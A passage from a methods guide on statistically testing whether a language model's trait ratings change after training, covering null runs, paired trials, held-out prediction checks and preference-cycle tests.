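7. Compare the changes with the critical values for the number of traits tested, first in rating points and then after dividing by each profile's standard deviation.
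8. Run the untrained model a second time with new trials. About 7 of the 144 traits should appear to change by more than 1.96 standard errors. If many more do, the standard errors are too small or something else in the procedure has changed.
9. Test both profiles for cycles before interpreting any change in the ratings.

Using the same trials for both versions makes the comparison fairer and the estimated changes more precise. With 25,000 trials per version, the standard error of a change falls from 26 to 22 points if the two results for the same trial have a correlation of 0.3. An analysis that treats the two runs as independent would overstate the standard error.

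Each profile should also predict choices that the fit did not use. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* tested this by fitting 50 models, each to a random 90% of the data, and checking their predictions on the remaining 10%. Its value ratings also predicted behavior on a separate set of questions, but only some of the time. If a trait profile predicts new choices well before training and poorly afterward, a single set of ratings no longer describes the model well, and the changes in those ratings are hard to interpret.

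When ratings are more spread out, fewer cycles occur by chance, so the cycle tests need a separate chance rate for each version of the model. For the same reason, a lower cycle rate after training is not evidence by itself that the model has become more coherent.

If the trained version has more cycles than chance would produce and the untrained version doesn't, the trained version may have learned to adapt its manner to the user. The rise in a single rating such as "gentle" would then depend on the mix of messages. Fitting ratings for both versions separately on each kind of message would show which kinds the change happened on.
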